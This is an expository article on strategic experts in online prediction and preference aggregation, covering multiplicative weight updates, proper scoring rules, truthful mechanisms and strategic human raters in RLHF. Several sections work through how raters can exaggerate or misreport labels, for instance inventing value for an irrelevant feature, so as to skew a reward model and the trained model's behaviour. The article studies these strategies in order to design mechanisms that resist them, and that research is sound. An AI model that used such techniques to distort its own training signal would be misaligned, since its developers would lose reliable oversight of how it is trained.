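# Experts who seek influence on outcomes rather than a reputation for accuracy

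## How advice and ratings are combined over many rounds

Polling websites, forecasting contests and companies that train language models all have to combine several people's judgements into one number or decision. They usually do this repeatedly, often with the same people. The same pollsters publish again before the next election, and the same raters compare a model's answers week after week. A system that keeps records can therefore give more weight to people whose past judgements proved accurate.

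Those people may have aims of their own, and researchers in economics and machine learning have modelled two. A weight-seeker wants the system to rely on him, so he values the share his report has in the combined result, now or later. A pollster whose living depends on his ranking is plausibly a weight-seeker. An outcome-seeker wants the combined result itself to land near the value he prefers. A rater who thinks chatbots should be blunter, and scores their answers accordingly, is an outcome-seeker. The two are easy to confuse because both submit the same kind of number to the same system.

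### The expert-advice protocol

In computer science, the standard model is called "prediction with expert advice", where an "expert" is any source of predictions, good or bad. Arora, Hazan and Kale introduce it in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* with an investor who hears a group of experts' opinions each morning, guesses whether a stock will rise or fall, and loses a dollar if he is wrong. He can keep a weight for each expert, lower it whenever that expert is wrong, and follow the side with more total weight. This works better than following the majority, which may be wrong every day.

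In that version the experts have no interests. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) gave them some in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, by separating what an expert thinks from what he sends in. One round then runs as follows:

1. Each expert forms a belief, which is his private probability that some event will happen.
2. Each expert sends a report between 0 and 1, which may differ from his belief.
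3. The system forms an aggregate from the reports.
4. The event happens or fails to happen, and the system records a 1 or a 0.
5. The system computes a loss, a measure of error, for its own aggregate and for each report.
6. The system adjusts the experts' weights, and the next round begins.

Steps 1 and 2 can differ in practice. Roughgarden and Schrijvers cite the "wet bias" of television-style weather forecasts, in which a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 5 percent may announce 25 percent, because the public dislikes being surprised by rain. For step 3, *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) considers two forms of aggregate. The system can take the weighted mean of the reports, or it can draw one expert at random, with probability equal to his share of the total weight, and adopt his report.

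The loss in most of this literature is quadratic: for a report *p* and a result *r*, it is (*p* − *r*)². Its attraction lies in what a forecaster expects from it. If he believes the event has probability *b* and reports *p*, his expected loss is

*b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*² = (*p* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

The expert has no control over the last term, and the first is zero only when he reports exactly *b*, so he minimizes his expected loss by reporting what he believes. If he believes the probability is 0.6, he expects a loss of 0.24 if he reports 0.6 and 0.40 if he rounds up to 1. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper.

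For step 6 the usual rule is the multiplicative weight update:

new weight = old weight × (1 − step size × loss).

The step size, a number up to one half, sets how much weight a forecaster loses after a bad round. For example, three forecasters start with a weight of 1 each and report probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 that a bill will pass, so the weighted mean is 0.3. The step size is a deliberately large 0.5, and the bill passes.

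| Report | Loss | New weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.595 | 27% |

If the three sent the same reports in the next round, the mean would be 0.34 instead of 0.3. All the weights have fallen, which is harmless because the mean depends only on their proportions.

Regret, the measure of how well the whole procedure does, is the system's total loss minus that of the best single expert, whom the system can identify only in hindsight. After this one round the system has lost 0.49 and the best forecaster 0.16, so regret is 0.33. Over many rounds the guarantees are surprisingly strong, given that they assume nothing about how the events come about. Arora and colleagues prove that the investor who follows the heavier side makes at most 2(1 + ε) times as many mistakes as the best expert, plus 2 ln *n*/ε, where ε is the step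 size and *n* the number of experts. With ten experts, a step size of 0.1 and a best expert who errs 100 times, he makes at most 266 mistakes. If he instead picks his side at random, in proportion to the weight behind it, the bound halves to 133 expected mistakes.

With a well-chosen step size, regret over *T* rounds grows only about as fast as the square root of *T*. Regret per round shrinks toward zero, so researchers call such a procedure "no-regret". But experts may not report what they believe, and a bound against the best *reports* is of little use if the person with the best beliefs has been reporting something else. Roughgarden and Schrijvers therefore score the best expert by what he believed. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) do the same in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* and call the resulting quantity belief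 regret.

### Raters in the training of language models

Training AI models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows the same structure. A company first trains a model to predict text, then uses people's judgements of its answers to change how it responds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one part of a longer "post-training" process, in which AI-generated data now replaces much of the work people once did. Leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

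*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's early method, in which paid workers saw two responses at each step of a conversation and chose the more helpful and honest one. The developers used many of these pairwise comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that assigns a score to every possible response. Reward models are usually fit with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of raters expected to prefer the higher-scoring response grows with the gap between the two scores. If three raters in ten prefer the first of two responses, a fit to that pair alone puts the first response's score about 0.85 below the second's.

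Training then shifts the model toward high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that this step can magnify small differences in the scores. Suppose the second of two responses scores 0.85 higher than the first. In the idealised version of the formula, a training strength of 1 cuts the odds of the first response against the second to three sevenths of their old value, and a strength of 3 cuts them to about a thirteenth. A rater who can nudge the fitted score may therefore affect the finished model much more than one would expect from a single label.

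Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO). As *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) explains, DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It treats the reward as implicit in the model's own probabilities. Developers also differ in when they collect data. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, from online RLHF, in which developers gather new comparisons during training. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly every week and gave the new versions to the workers. Lambert describes commercial contracts that last about six weeks, with a delivery each week.

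Weekly rounds with the same raters resemble the expert-advice protocol, and Hao and Duan (2024) model them that way in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*. In their model, each rater reports a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly he favours the first response in each pair. The system takes the weighted mean, trains on it with DPO, and releases the new model to customers. Customers' experience then reveals which response was better, as a 1 or a 0, and the system updates the raters' weights with the multiplicative rule and quadratic loss. In practice, raters seldom give a probability. They choose one response or mark a point on a short scale, which developers often reduce to a yes or no. Hao and Duan also note that developers normally give all raters equal weight and never update the weights.

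### A belief about a fact and a preference about what should happen

Hao and Duan call the rater's number a preference, but they also assume that the rater regards it as the probability that the "ground-truth" preference will turn out to be 1. A rater who favours the first response at 0.7 is therefore in effect forecasting, with 70 percent confidence, that customers will favour it too. This assumption allows the system to score the rater's preference as a forecast.

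Sometimes the assumption is reasonable. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three roles that a rater might play:

- He may extend the designers' judgement to cases they have no time for, in which case he is guessing what they would say.
- He may supply evidence, either about a plain fact, such as whether an answer is true, or about what the wider community thinks.
- He may have authority, as one of a representative group with a right to settle how the system behaves.

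In the first two roles, the rater reports a belief that can be checked against the designers' own labels, the facts, or a survey of users. In the third, he reports what he wants to happen. According to Coyne, evidence gives the designers a reason to believe something, which they may then act on, while authority gives them a reason to act directly. He concludes that when raters exercise authority, it is inappropriate to test whether they agree with the designers' labels or with each other, because there is no common answer for them to converge on.

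The wording of a task can lead a rater to report either a belief or a preference. "Would most people find this offensive?" calls for a belief, even though it is about other people's feelings, while "Should the system be able to produce this?" calls for a preference. Coyne finds many real instructions too vague to make clear which is wanted, so the labels from a single project probably mix guesses about the designers, judgements of fact and personal wishes, and no one can tell from a submitted 0.7 alone which of these produced it.

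Halpern and colleagues make a similar point by analysing the algorithm. Standard reward modelling treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. When raters want different things, the fitted reward is a compromise between them, so the fitting procedure acts as a voting rule even if nobody chose it as one. Under ideal conditions, with unlimited comparisons and unrestricted scores, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses exactly as the Borda count would. The Borda count is a voting method that here scores each response by how often it beats a randomly drawn rival.

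### When honesty is the best report

In economics, a "mechanism" is the full set of rules that turn reports into an aggregate, new weights and perhaps payments. A mechanism makes truth-telling optimal if no participant can expect to do better, by his own standards, with any other report. The rules needed for this depend on what the participants want.

For a weight-seeker with a belief, Freeman and colleagues require accuracy-based incentive compatibility, which means that an honest report gives him at least as high an expected weight in the next round as any other report would. He calculates the expectation from his own belief, and the condition must hold whatever the others report and whatever has happened before. An outcome-seeker judges a report by where the aggregate ends up, and his honest report is his ideal point, the value he would choose for the aggregate if he alone decided. The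 corresponding standard for him is strategyproofness, which means that no misreport ever gets him an outcome he prefers to the one he would get by reporting honestly, whatever the others do.

Requiring only that honesty earn an expert a weight at least as high as any other report would is a weak demand. A system that kept all weights equal forever would meet it for weight-seekers, since no report could change anyone's weight, but they would have no reason to be honest. Komiyama and colleagues therefore insist on strict truthfulness, under which honesty is the only best report. They also make the practical argument that an expert who can't gain from a clever report can put the effort into forming a better belief. Freeman and colleagues make the related point that without such a guarantee, every expert has to study the algorithm and guess his rivals' reports before deciding what to say.

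An expert's incentives also depend on how far ahead he looks. A myopic expert cares only about his weight in the next round. Komiyama and colleagues generalize this by letting an expert attach any value to being chosen in each future round. Their "all's well that ends well" expert, for example, puts all the value on the final selection. Honesty can be the best strategy for a myopic expert but not for this one. In a contest with one prize, a forecaster in fifth place before the last question gains nothing by reporting 0.6 if the four people above him also report 0.6, and he may do better to gamble on 1. If a mechanism makes honesty best for each future round considered separately, it also makes honesty best for any mixture of those rounds. Hao and Duan's raters look ahead in this sense, since their payoff is the sum of their weights over all rounds. So do the workers in *Truthful Online Preference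 Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), who seek long-term influence or payment.

### Three raters and one number

Suppose a company wants to decide how often its model should answer a certain kind of medical question without a long string of caveats. It asks three raters for a number between 0 and 1, gives each a weight of one third, and trains the model toward the mean. Each rater wants the mean to be as close as possible to his own ideal point, which is 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. If all three report honestly, the mean is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1)/3 = 0.3.

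These numbers are the same as those of the three forecasters who predicted whether the bill would pass, so the mean is also the same. The bill's passage showed that 0.6 had been the best report and gave the system grounds to raise that forecaster's share. Here, no event will show that A was right about medical questions and C wrong, because neither made a prediction. The honest mean is 0.3 below what A wants, 0.1 above what B wants and 0.2 above what C wants. Each of them can shift the mean by a third of any change in his own report, so A has a motive to exaggerate upward, and B and C have a motive to exaggerate downward.

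## Experts who want a high weight

The three forecasters who predicted whether the bill would pass may not care whether it passes and may only want the system to rely on them more next time. Bayarri and DeGroot (1989) formalised this motive in *Optimal Reporting of Predictions*. In their problem, a decision maker assigns each expert a weight and updates it after seeing the result. Each expert tries to maximise his updated weight, so his report may differ from his honest prediction.

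Election polling is a practical example. The website FiveThirtyEight averaged the polls, gave more weight to pollsters with better records and published a rating for each of them. Roughgarden and Schrijvers point out that a pollster with a low rating could lose future business, and they ask whether the ratings might distort the polls. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, suggest that pollsters might take risks and publish more extreme numbers to climb the leaderboard.

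### Weight as a running total

In Roughgarden and Schrijvers's model, the system multiplies an expert's weight *w* by a factor *f*(*p*, *r*) that depends on his report *p* and the result *r*. If he believes the event has probability *b*, he expects his new weight to be

*w* × [*b* *f*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *b*) *f*(*p*, 0)].

A weight-seeker picks the report that makes the bracket largest. Nobody else's report appears in it, so he can ignore the other experts.

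His best report depends on how the system measures error. FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute loss, which is the plain distance |*p* − *r*|. With step size η, the factor is then 1 − η|*p* − *r*|, and its expected value is

1 − η[*b* + (1 − 2*b*)*p*].

This is a straight line in *p*, so the best report is either 0 or 1. An expert who believes 0.49 should report 0, and one who believes 0.51 should report 1. Reporting 0 only reduces the first expert's expected loss from 0.4998 to 0.49, but it can harm the system much more. In Roughgarden and Schrijvers's example, a second expert is certain that the event will happen and reports 1. The two experts' beliefs average 0.745, which clearly favours the event, but their reports average 0.5, a tie.

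If every expert is honest, a system that follows the side with more weight has, in the long run, at most about twice the loss of the best expert. Roughgarden and Schrijvers construct a case in which experts who seek weight raise this to four times. One expert always reports 0 and the other always reports 1, and every event goes against the side the system picks, so the system loses a full point each round. Each expert is in fact certain in the rounds where he is right and almost undecided in the rounds where he is wrong. The better expert is wrong in at most half the rounds and, judged by his beliefs, loses only about half a point in each of them, so his total loss is about a quarter of the system's.

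Quadratic loss removes the problem because it is proper, so the expected factor is highest when the expert reports his belief. More generally, Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that multiplying weights by *f* makes honesty optimal exactly when *f* is a proper scoring rule, which is like a proper loss except that experts want a high score. The result also holds if several experts collude to maximise their combined weight, because each expert's weight still depends only on his own report, and honesty maximises each expected weight.

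A designer who cares about absolute error might therefore update the weights with a proper rule but still judge the system's own predictions by absolute loss. This helps, but the guarantees are still weaker than those available with honest experts. The best deterministic method that Roughgarden and Schrijvers found has up to 2 + √2 (about 3.4) times the loss of the best expert. Their best randomised method has up to 2.62 times that loss, whereas the ratio can be close to 1 with honest experts. They also prove that, under mild conditions, no weight-based method achieves vanishing regret for absolute loss when the experts seek weight.

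The trouble comes from experts who report probabilities near 0.5. An expert who reports 0.5 every time has the same average absolute loss as one who alternates between being completely right and completely wrong. Any strictly proper rule must give the first expert a lower average loss, because otherwise an expert who believed 0.5 would have no reason to report it. Under quadratic loss, the first loses 0.25 a round and the second loses 0.5 on average. The first therefore accumulates weight that his absolute errors don't justify, and if he later starts making confident mistakes, the system may follow him for a long time.

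### Weight as a share

Freeman and colleagues object to how this model measures success. If the system doubles every expert's weight, everyone is better off by Roughgarden and Schrijvers's measure, but no one has more influence than before. Reputation is mostly relative, so Freeman and colleagues assume that an expert cares about his share of the total weight. The literature calls this share "normalised" weight and the expert's own weight, before dividing by the total, "unnormalised" weight.

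The change looks harmless but breaks the honesty result, even with quadratic loss. Take three experts who start with a weight of 1 each and a step size of 0.5. The first believes the event has probability 0.5, and the other two report 0. In this version of Freeman and colleagues' example, the first expert's best report is about 0.533:

| First expert's report | New share if the event happens | New share if it does not | Expected new share |
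|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 46.67% | 30.43% | 38.55% |
| 0.533 | 47.12% | 30.02% | 38.57% |

Extra weight raises the first expert's share more when his rivals are weak. If the event happens, each of his two rivals loses half his weight, which leaves them a combined weight of 1 instead of 2. Starting from the honest report, another hundredth of a point therefore raises the first expert's share by 0.28 percentage points if the event happens and by 0.24 if it does not, so he shifts his report toward the event. This slightly lowers his expected running total, from 0.8750 to 0.8745, but raises his expected share.

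A gain of two hundredths of a percentage point may not tempt anyone. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) shows that the distortion must stay small in a close relative of the standard rule, where each expert's weight is an exponential function of his total score. If the step size η is below one quarter, any report more than 4η from the expert's belief is strictly dominated, meaning that some other report gives him a better chance of selection whatever the others do. At a step size of 0.01, a sensible expert therefore stays within 0.04 of his belief. When a system makes small updates, the main reason to make exact honesty the best strategy is to spare experts the work of finding the best lie, more than to improve accuracy.

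Contests that give everything to the highest scorer are much worse, because a tiny difference in score can move a forecaster's share from 0 to 1. Frongillo and colleagues imagine an event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is by far the best forecaster but can't win, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't. If she reports 0 or 1, she wins half the time. Frongillo and colleagues also mention a real case, a 2017 Kaggle contest on college basketball whose winner admitted to skewing his predictions. According to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), most real-world forecasting takes place in competitions that reward only the top ranks. The Good Judgment Project, for example, gave its top 2 percent the title of "superforecaster" and paid for their travel to a conference.

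*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that such contests do not always become roughly truthful when they include enough events, although forecasters have long assumed that they do. However many events there are, the best forecaster can have a reason to report more moderate probabilities than he believes, to protect his lead. The paper also finds that two contestants will report approximately honestly if they are sufficiently unsure of the events and of which of them is better.

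### A weight that depends on relative loss

Freeman and colleagues' remedy is to update the shares directly, without first computing running totals and then dividing:

new share = old share × [1 − η(own loss − average loss)].

The average weights each expert's loss by his current share. An expert's share rises if he does better than this average and falls if he does worse. The changes cancel, so the shares still add up to 1 and the system doesn't need to divide them by their total.

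To see why honesty is now optimal, write *s* for an expert's old share and ℓ for his loss. His own loss also enters the average, with weight *s*. Separating it from the others' losses gives

new share = *s*[1 − η(1 − *s*)ℓ + η × (the others' losses, each times its share)].

His report affects only ℓ, whose coefficient is negative and fixed before the round begins. He therefore maximises his expected share by minimising his expected quadratic loss, which he does by reporting *b*. In the three-expert example, the honest report of 0.5 now gives an expected share of 36.11 percent, while a report of 0.533 gives 36.10 percent.

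The rule comes from the theory of wagering, in which forecasters stake money on their predictions and the pool goes disproportionately to the more accurate. Here each expert stakes a fraction η of his share in every round. Freeman and colleagues limit the stake because an expert who could lose his whole share in one bad round might take a very long time to recover. In *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, Zimmert and Marinov (2024) state the general principle that an expert has no reason to misreport if the loss is proper and his new probability of selection is a linear, decreasing function of his loss.

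Honesty costs little in the regret bound. For *K* experts over *T* rounds, Freeman and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 2√(*T* ln *K*).

In the proof, the best expert's share starts at 1/*K*, and each round multiplies it by 1 − η*L*, where *L* is his loss minus the average. His share can never exceed 1, so its logarithm is at most zero. A standard inequality for logarithms then implies that the regret, which is the average loss summed over all rounds minus his total loss, is at most ln *K*/η + η*T*. Choosing η = √(ln *K*/*T*) gives the bound. With ten experts, the bound is about 96 over 1,000 rounds, or just under 0.1 a round, and under 0.01 a round over 100,000 rounds. Because the experts report honestly, the bound also holds when regret is measured against the best expert's beliefs.

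Freeman and colleagues tested the rule on a FiveThirtyEight contest in which people gave probabilities for the 267 games of an American football season. Over 15,000 people took part in 2018–2019, and 302 of them predicted every game. In groups drawn from those 302, the new rule had almost the same regret as the standard multiplicative one. Both did worse than an exponential rule that is especially well suited to quadratic loss but does not guarantee honesty. The researchers applied every rule to the same recorded predictions, so the comparison measures how much accuracy the new rule loses but not how much people's reports would improve under it.

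The guarantee covers experts who look one round ahead and a system that receives every report. For experts who care about later rounds, Komiyama and colleagues gave the first exactly truthful method whose average regret per round vanishes. Its total regret grows roughly as √(*TK*). If the system receives a report only from the expert it selects, Freeman and colleagues' adapted rule has total regret of order *T*^(2/3). Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024) prove in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* that this rule can't do better. Zimmert and Marinov use other rules to reach roughly √(*TK*) for short-sighted experts, while Komiyama and colleagues' version for far-sighted experts stays near *T*^(2/3).

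*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) applies the betting idea to language models. Each model submits a forecast and chooses a wager, which serves as the forecast's weight. If a model estimates that it will outscore a benchmark built from the other models by an amount *A*, a wager of *m* earns it *mA* − *cm*² on average, where *c* is a constant set by the designer. The best wager is *A*/(2*c*), so a model that estimates a larger advantage takes a larger weight. The models' objective is to maximise their payout, with no separate term for weight.

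### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs of exact honesty for weight-seekers share one step. The expert's expected weight falls as his expected loss rises, and his expected loss is lowest when he reports his belief. Four premises stand behind that step:

1. The system observes the result. Without it there is no loss to compute. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) models an adviser who recommends either a risky or a safe action. Observers learn whether the risky action would have worked only if the client takes it, so no one can ever show that a recommendation to play safe was wrong.

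2. The report does not affect the result. A prominent analyst who predicts a run on a bank may help to start one. Suppose a published forecast pulls the event's probability halfway toward the number published. An expert who would otherwise put the probability at 0.6 then expects a quadratic loss of 0.24 if he reports 0.6, and only 0.20 if he reports 1.

3. The report states a belief about a fact. Expected quadratic loss depends on how far a report lies from a probability *b*, so there must be some event that *b* is the probability of. Hao and Duan satisfy this premise by assuming that their raters forecast customers' preferences.

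4. The expert's payoff is his weight and nothing else. Weather forecasters with a "wet bias" break this premise, because they also care how the public will react. So does an expert who builds up weight now in order to sway a later decision.

The wording of these papers makes the fourth premise easy to miss. Roughgarden and Schrijvers write of experts who seek "credibility", and Mortazavi and colleagues of "reputation-seeking" experts, but Freeman and colleagues say that experts want to "maximize their influence on the learning algorithm's predictions". Sadeghi and Fazel, who extend the model to systems that select several experts at once, also call the goal influence. In the last two papers, the expert maximises his probability of being selected in the next round. An expert whose share rises from a third to 40 percent has gained influence in this sense, even if the aggregate moves away from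 the value he wants.

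## Raters who want the decision moved

Rater A wants the model to answer medical questions without long caveats 60 percent of the time. He gains nothing from a larger weight if the mean ends up further from 0.6. He is an outcome-seeker, meaning his payoff *u*(*y*) depends only on the aggregate *y*, so his own weight matters to him only through its effect on *y*. Economists usually assume that *u* is single-peaked, meaning it is highest at his ideal point *b* and falls as *y* moves away from *b* in either direction. The simplest example is the negative of the distance, −|*y* − *b*|.

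Some papers describe raters who want to move the decision but model them as seeking only weight. Hao and Duan write that each rater wants to pull the aggregate toward his own preference, and they mention a user who rates a response 0 or 10 to move the overall rating as far as he can. They infer that a rater wants a large weight, and they make weight his whole payoff. But a rater can also pull a mean by sending a more extreme report, as the user who enters a 10 does.

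### Estimate, policy and ranking

In the three-rater example, the mean is the decision. In RLHF, a rater may want to move the estimated reward, the policy (how the trained model responds) or a ranking of responses based on the estimate. A rater who cares about the policy may lie about different things from one who cares about the estimate.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) define a rater's payoff as the average reward that the trained model's behavior earns by his own standards. They argue that this is more realistic than Hao and Duan's model because people care more about how the trained model behaves than about an intermediate estimate. In their worst case, a rater overstates his interest in a feature that nobody, including him, cares about.

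For example, suppose a reward model scores responses on bluntness and bullet points, using the average of three raters' values. Rater A values bluntness at +1, B and C value it at −1, and nobody cares about bullet points. The average value of bluntness is −1/3, so training favours gentle answers. Now suppose the available blunt answers use bullet points and the gentle ones don't. If A pretends to value bullet points at +2, their average value becomes 2/3. A blunt answer then scores 1/3 and a gentle one 0, so training favours bluntness. A gets the policy he wants by distorting the estimate for bullet points, which he doesn't care about. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for one published training method, a single strategic rater can in the worst case leave the group with a policy that is almost worthless to it, even when a very good one is available.

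*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also measures a rater's payoff by the model's behaviour after release. It summarises a model by its "impact", a list of how much of each feature the model's choices deliver on the questions users ask. A rater's payoff is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by how much he values the feature. If users never ask a certain kind of question, the model's answers to it don't affect his payoff, but he can still use his labels on such questions to influence how the model answers the questions users do ask.

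*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count implicit in standard reward modelling can give raters who care about the ranking a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose three raters compare four responses, W, X, Y and Z, in every possible pair. The first rater's honest order is X, Y, Z, W, and the other two both have Y, X, Z, W. Y wins eight of its nine comparisons and X wins seven, so Y comes first. If the first rater pretends that Y is the worst of the four, Y wins only six and X comes first. He already prefers X to Y, so he only has to lie about Y against Z and Y against W.

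### The best report under a weighted mean

When the system takes a weighted mean, an outcome-seeker can calculate his best report exactly. Let *w* be his weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let *S* be the sum of the others' reports, each multiplied by its weight. If he reports *r*, the mean is

*y* = *wr* + *S*.

He wants *y* to equal *b*, so he solves for *r*:

best report = (*b* − *S*)/*w*, cut off at 0 and 1.

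Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, state this rule for people who vote on how to divide public money. Each voter works out which report would bring the mean to his ideal point. If that report lies between 0 and 1, he submits it and gets exactly what he wants. If it is above 1, he reports 1 to bring the mean as close to his ideal point as he can. If it is below 0, the mean will exceed his ideal point whatever he reports, so he reports 0.

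In the medical example, each rater has a weight of one third. Each row of the table assumes that two of the raters are honest. If the third were honest too, the mean would be 0.3.

| Rater | Ideal point | *S* | (*b* − *S*)/*w* | Best report | Resulting mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.433 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.233 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.233 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.267 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.267 |

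If all three exaggerate, A reports 1, B and C report 0, and the mean is 0.333. The distortions largely cancel out. B and C are each slightly worse off than if everyone had been honest, but either would do even worse by being honest alone. If B went back to reporting 0.2, the mean would rise to 0.4, twice what he wants.

An outcome-seeker doesn't always report a value at the end of the scale. Suppose a fourth person, D, takes A's place and wants a mean of 0.3, while B and C honestly report 0.2 and 0.1. D's best report is 3 × 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6, which makes the mean exactly 0.3. An honest A would also have reported 0.6. The system receives the same three numbers in both cases, so it cannot distinguish D from A.

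D needs to know roughly what the others will report before he can work out his 0.6. A only needs to be sure that the mean will stay below 0.6 even if he reports 1, and then he can report 1 without calculating anything.

Most raters choose between two responses rather than giving a number, but they can still exaggerate their preferences. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, a rater picks a set of values that differs from his true one and labels every pair as someone with the false values would. Suppose he honestly prefers blunt answers in 60 percent of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, his honest labels imply that a blunt answer's score is about 0.41 higher than a gentle one's. If he chooses the blunt answer 90 percent of the time, the implied gap is 2.20, more than five times as large. His preference looks stronger because he chooses blunt answers more consistently than he honestly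 would, but no single label has to look odd, since he might honestly have given any one of them.

### When everyone exaggerates

The outcome of 0.333 is a Nash equilibrium: no rater can do better by changing only his own report. Renault and Trannoy prove that averaging always has an equilibrium when preferences are single-peaked, and that every equilibrium gives the same mean.

Suppose the mean has settled at *y*. Anyone whose ideal point is above *y* must be reporting 1, because otherwise he could gain by raising his report. Likewise, anyone whose ideal point is below *y* must be reporting 0. Only a person who wants exactly *y* may report something in between. If there is no such person, the mean equals the total weight of the people who want it to be higher. As *y* rises, fewer people want it higher still, so only one value of *y* is possible.

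The equilibrium is exactly the median of the raters' ideal points and the running totals of their weights, pooled together. The running totals come from adding the weights one at a time, from the rater with the highest ideal point to the one with the lowest, and stopping before the last rater. In the medical example, the ideal points are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 and the running totals are 0.333 and 0.667, so the median is 0.333. Renault and Trannoy's own example has four voters with equal weights who want 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The running totals are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the outcome is 0.5.

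A designer might choose the mean because it responds to how far apart people are, a normative argument that Renault and Trannoy (2011) give in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*. Most of that advantage disappears in equilibrium. If A wanted 0.9 instead of 0.6, the mean of honest reports would rise from 0.3 to 0.4, but the equilibrium mean would stay at 0.333 because A is already reporting 1.

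The damage from exaggeration depends on the group. Renault and Trannoy show that in a large group whose ideal points average 0.5, the equilibrium can fall anywhere from about 0.29 to 0.71. It reaches the upper end if, for example, people who want 0.71 hold 71 percent of the weight and the rest want 0. Honest reports would average about 0.5, but if the larger camp all report 1 and the others report 0, the mean is 0.71, exactly what the larger camp wants. The shift can be slightly bigger when the honest mean is off-centre. If half the group wants 0.5 and half wants 0, exaggeration moves the mean from 0.25 to 0.5.

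The 2011 paper credits Bilodeau with the argument that, in equilibrium, no group of voters can all benefit by changing their reports together. It also cites a result that, in large populations, the equilibrium approaches the same value whether or not voters know each other's preferences.

Renault and Trannoy find some support for the theory in a French training tax, which in 2011 took 0.5 percent of each firm's payroll and let the firm choose which schools or training programmes received the money. With two possible recipients, this is a vote by weighted average, with each firm weighted by its share of the tax. Firms may split their contribution, but most, especially small ones, give it all to one institution. The theory predicts this all-or-nothing behaviour in equilibrium, although a small firm might also choose one school because it has ties to only one or wants less paperwork. In a 2010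 experiment by Marchese and Montefiori, which Renault and Trannoy call the first on the subject, people misreported less than the theory predicts, and the outcome fell between the honest mean and the equilibrium.

*Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (2026) extends the analysis to a wider class of rules that includes the mean, and concludes that extreme exaggeration is inevitable in such games. It also observes that the mean is still the usual way to combine numerical reports. When the stakes are high, organisers seldom replace it with the median. They tend to modify it instead, as skating competitions do by discarding the most extreme scores.

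### Two questions about motive

An outcome-seeker and a weight-seeker may send identical reports, so a report alone doesn't reveal the motive. Two hypothetical questions about someone who misreports are more useful:

- Would he still misreport if nothing he reported could change his weight?
- Would he still misreport if nothing he reported could change the decision, or any later decision?

A rater who seeks weight stops once he can't affect his weight, and one who seeks outcomes stops once he can't affect the decision. A rater who would stop in either situation wants weight only to sway decisions, while one who would continue in both has both motives or a different one.

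Most RLHF developers already keep all weights equal, which is the change in the first question. A rater who deliberately skews his labels under those conditions isn't trying to raise his weight. He might still be trying to keep his job, which is a kind of weight, if his employer drops people whose labels look unusual.

| Participant | If his weight can't change | If no decision can change |
|---|---|---|
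| Pollster chasing a rating | Stops | Carries on |
| Division head who wants her product approved | Carries on | Stops |
| Weather forecaster who fears complaints | Carries on | Carries on |
| Careless rater | Carries on | Carries on |
| Saboteur | Carries on | Stops |

The pollster in Roughgarden and Schrijvers's example loses his reason to exaggerate if the polling website freezes his rating. Freezing only his weight in the polling average would not be enough, because clients can see the rating. Another pollster might skew his numbers so that the average shows his party ahead. He would keep doing this even if his rating were frozen, and would stop only if the average no longer depended on his polls.

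The division head is an example from *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012). Her company's chief strategy officer asks her how likely demand for a new product is to be high, and he will fund development if the probability is above some threshold. She gains influence in the company if he funds the product, but loses some if it then fails. Unlike rater A, she has a belief about a fact as well as a preference about the decision.

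Suppose the officer approves whenever the reported probability of high demand is above 0.5. Approval is worth 10 to her if demand is high and −2 if it is low, and rejection is worth 0. If she believes the probability of high demand is *p*, she expects 12*p* − 2 from approval, so she wants it whenever *p* is above one sixth. At a belief of 0.4, an honest report leads to rejection and gets her 0, while any report above 0.5, whether 0.51 or 1, gets her an expected 2.8. If she believes 0.7 or 0.1, she and the officer want the same decision, so she can report honestly.

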